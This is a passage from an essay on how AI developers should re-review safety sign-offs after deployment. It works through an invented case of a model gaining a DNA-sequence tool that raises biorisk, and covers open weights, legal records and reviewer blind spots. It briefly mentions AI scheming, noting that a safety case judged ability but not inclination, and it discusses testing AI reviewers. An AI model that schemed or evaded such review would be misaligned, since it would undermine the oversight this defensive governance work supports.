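| Preserve the record | Proposal |
| Reconstruct what people knew, and when | The chronology of the New Orleans levees |
| Judge the sign-off and the continuation decision separately | Proposal |
| Recalculate the risk | The break-even method used for the particle collider |
| Find other approvals that share the assumption | The US accident board's advice after the 737 MAX crashes |
| Continue, restrict or withdraw | The EU's code of practice |
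| Publish the result | Barrett and colleagues |
| Check the fix later | The follow-up stage of the Army's after-action review, with a test added as a proposal |

Before any of this, the company switches off the DNA program for ordinary users. TEPCO took no similarly inexpensive precaution while it studied its tsunami estimate.

The company appoints a reviewer who had no part in the April approval. She copies the file, the test results, the software settings and the relevant messages before anyone can change them. To limit hindsight bias, she gives two colleagues a version of the file that ends on 14 April and does not tell them about the DNA program.

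The two colleagues think the approval was reasonable but thinly supported. The company's test is the weakest part, because Hong and colleagues found a gap between how well AI models do on written tests and how much they help people in the lab, so two models with equal scores might help novices by different amounts. The biologist had raised this point, and the managers had responded by keeping the company's filters on, which the models in the trial lacked, and by setting triggers. People are also getting better at using AI, so an unchanged model could become more helpful over time, and the October deadline allowed for that. The reviewer concludes that the April decision was sound.

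The decision to continue after 6 July was not justified, because the key assumption lost its support that day, although nobody noticed for eight weeks. In the trial, AI models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so a program that corrects sequences removes one obstacle that had kept their help modest. If it makes the model 50% more helpful, the chance that the model more than doubles a novice's success rises from about 13% to about 55%. The reviewer doesn't know whether the increase is really 50%, but to keep the approval on its existing terms she would have to believe it was below 10%, and nothing in the file supports that.

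She then searches for other approvals that cite the trial and finds one from May, when the company launched a version for universities with the DNA program already built in. Someone had copied the April paragraph into the new file word for word, but this approval, unlike the April one, was wrong from the start.

The company keeps the general model available and restricts both versions of the DNA program to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Staff also search for signs of misuse in conversations from the weeks when the program was open. If the company could not separate the program from the model, it would have to withdraw both until it had better evidence.

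It publishes a summary with its verdict on each decision, but leaves out the biological questions that the program helped the model answer. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

The product team did not know about the trigger, so blaming its members would achieve little. The company instead changes its release software so that nobody can launch a new tool until the owner of each affected approval agrees. In November the reviewer tests this by asking an engineer to try launching a harmless scientific tool without that agreement. A successful launch would show, without causing harm, that the fix had failed.

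A new laboratory trial could improve the company's key assumption, but the results can take months to appear. Hong and colleagues published theirs almost six months after their trial ended. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cheaper study, in which novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The study covered one pathogen, had few participants and a significant outlier, and did not test the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. But a study that small could easily miss a real effect, so a reviewer should conclude only that it did not find one. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

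### Models that last only a few months

A developer may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. Barrett and colleagues spent three months reviewing a safety case that was meant to cover only about four months, with six people working on the review for about a day a week.

Assumptions often stay in use after the models they were written for are retired, because staff copy them into the next model's file. DeepMind did something similar openly when it extended its argument to Gemini's successors. The reviewer of a retired model should therefore start by looking for other approvals that rely on the same assumption. If there are none, the reviewer can write a short note and end the review.

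A quick review can also catch a lot. Before their detailed analysis, the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each read it alone and wrote down their doubts. Together they noticed many of the problems they later examined in detail, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. A developer in a hurry could pay two or three experienced outsiders to spend a day each reading the case, and commission a longer review only if they found something serious.

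### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. If the sign-off turns out to be wrong, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

People who approve such a release have to consider what others will be able to do with the model later. Suppose better tools made the invented company's model 2% more helpful to novices each month. It would reach the 20% limit in less than five months. The company could then restrict the model on its own website, but not the copies people had already downloaded. The managers should therefore refuse to publish the weights in April unless they expect the model to stay within the limit even after other people have improved it. A cautious alternative is to offer the model through the website first and publish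 the weights later, so that the company can hold at least one review before the release becomes irreversible.

Developers can argue that similar models are already available, so one more makes little difference. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to judge how much risk the release would add. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if each developer accepts slightly more risk than the last, the total increase could become large without anyone approving it, as happened with damaged O-rings at NASA. Lee and colleagues also found that safety cases often compare a system with a baseline without specifying how well established the baseline's own safety is.

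A review is still worth holding after the model's weights have been published. The developer can correct its next release and warn those who can reduce the harm, such as companies that make DNA to order and can screen their customers.

### Records that could end up in court

Lawyers may advise managers to write down as little as possible. If someone misused the invented company's model, a plaintiff would certainly quote the biologist's objection from April.

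Having no records can be just as awkward, because managers will struggle to show a court that they considered the evidence. In the invented case, the file is the managers' best defence because it shows that they heard the objection, kept the filters on and set triggers. A file is much less helpful to a company that ignored a trigger, but a review procedure shouldn't protect a company from the consequences of doing that.

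Some honest people will still take a risk by speaking openly. Barrett and colleagues recommend a no-blame culture in which the organisation is the author of its safety case. This would protect an analyst who points out a weakness. A named manager should still sign the approval, because the Nimrod's safety case passed through three organisations that each relied on the others. Governments could also give safety reviews some of the limited protection that aviation investigators can offer witnesses, although that would make it harder for victims to prove their case.

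### Reviewers with the same blind spot

A reviewer from the same company may share the approvers' beliefs, and so may an AI reviewer built by that company, such as the Claude model that checked Anthropic's report on the danger from Claude models. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of false assumptions will together miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same ones.

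Outside reviewers are more useful if they form their own view before they hear the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for judging how a system could cause harm and how strong the evidence is, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. But they had little contact with DeepMind, so they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, which an insider could have quickly told them. They also lost track of some early doubts, and found at the end of the project that nobody had developed the point that the safety case covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

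A company could test its reviewers, human or AI, by planting false assumptions in copies of old files and counting how many they find. The test is better at exposing poor reviewers than at identifying good ones, because a reviewer who finds nine out of ten planted assumptions may still miss mistakes that nobody at the company would think of planting.

### Reviews that turn into paperwork

The Nimrod's safety case shows the danger of treating a review as a document to be finished. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case builds understanding only in a culture where people do not treat it as "a compliance deliverable". More frequent reviews could make this problem worse, because staff who have approved the same file five times will probably skim it the sixth.

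A short list of triggers produces fewer false alarms, so staff are more likely to take each alarm seriously. If each trigger has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, a file with 40 triggers will produce about two false alarms a month, while a file with five will produce about one every four months. Dewar reports in RAND's book that a typical use of his method uncovers one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so a developer shouldn't need dozens of extra triggers to cover the assumptions it had overlooked.

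The company should also count how often reviews change anything. If every review in a year ends with a decision to continue, either the approvals were good or the reviewers have stopped looking for problems. Planting errors for the reviewers to find would help show which. In 1993 RAND conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and proposed judging a method by whether planners found it useful. That standard is too lenient for a safety review, because managers who want quick approval will find an undemanding review useful.
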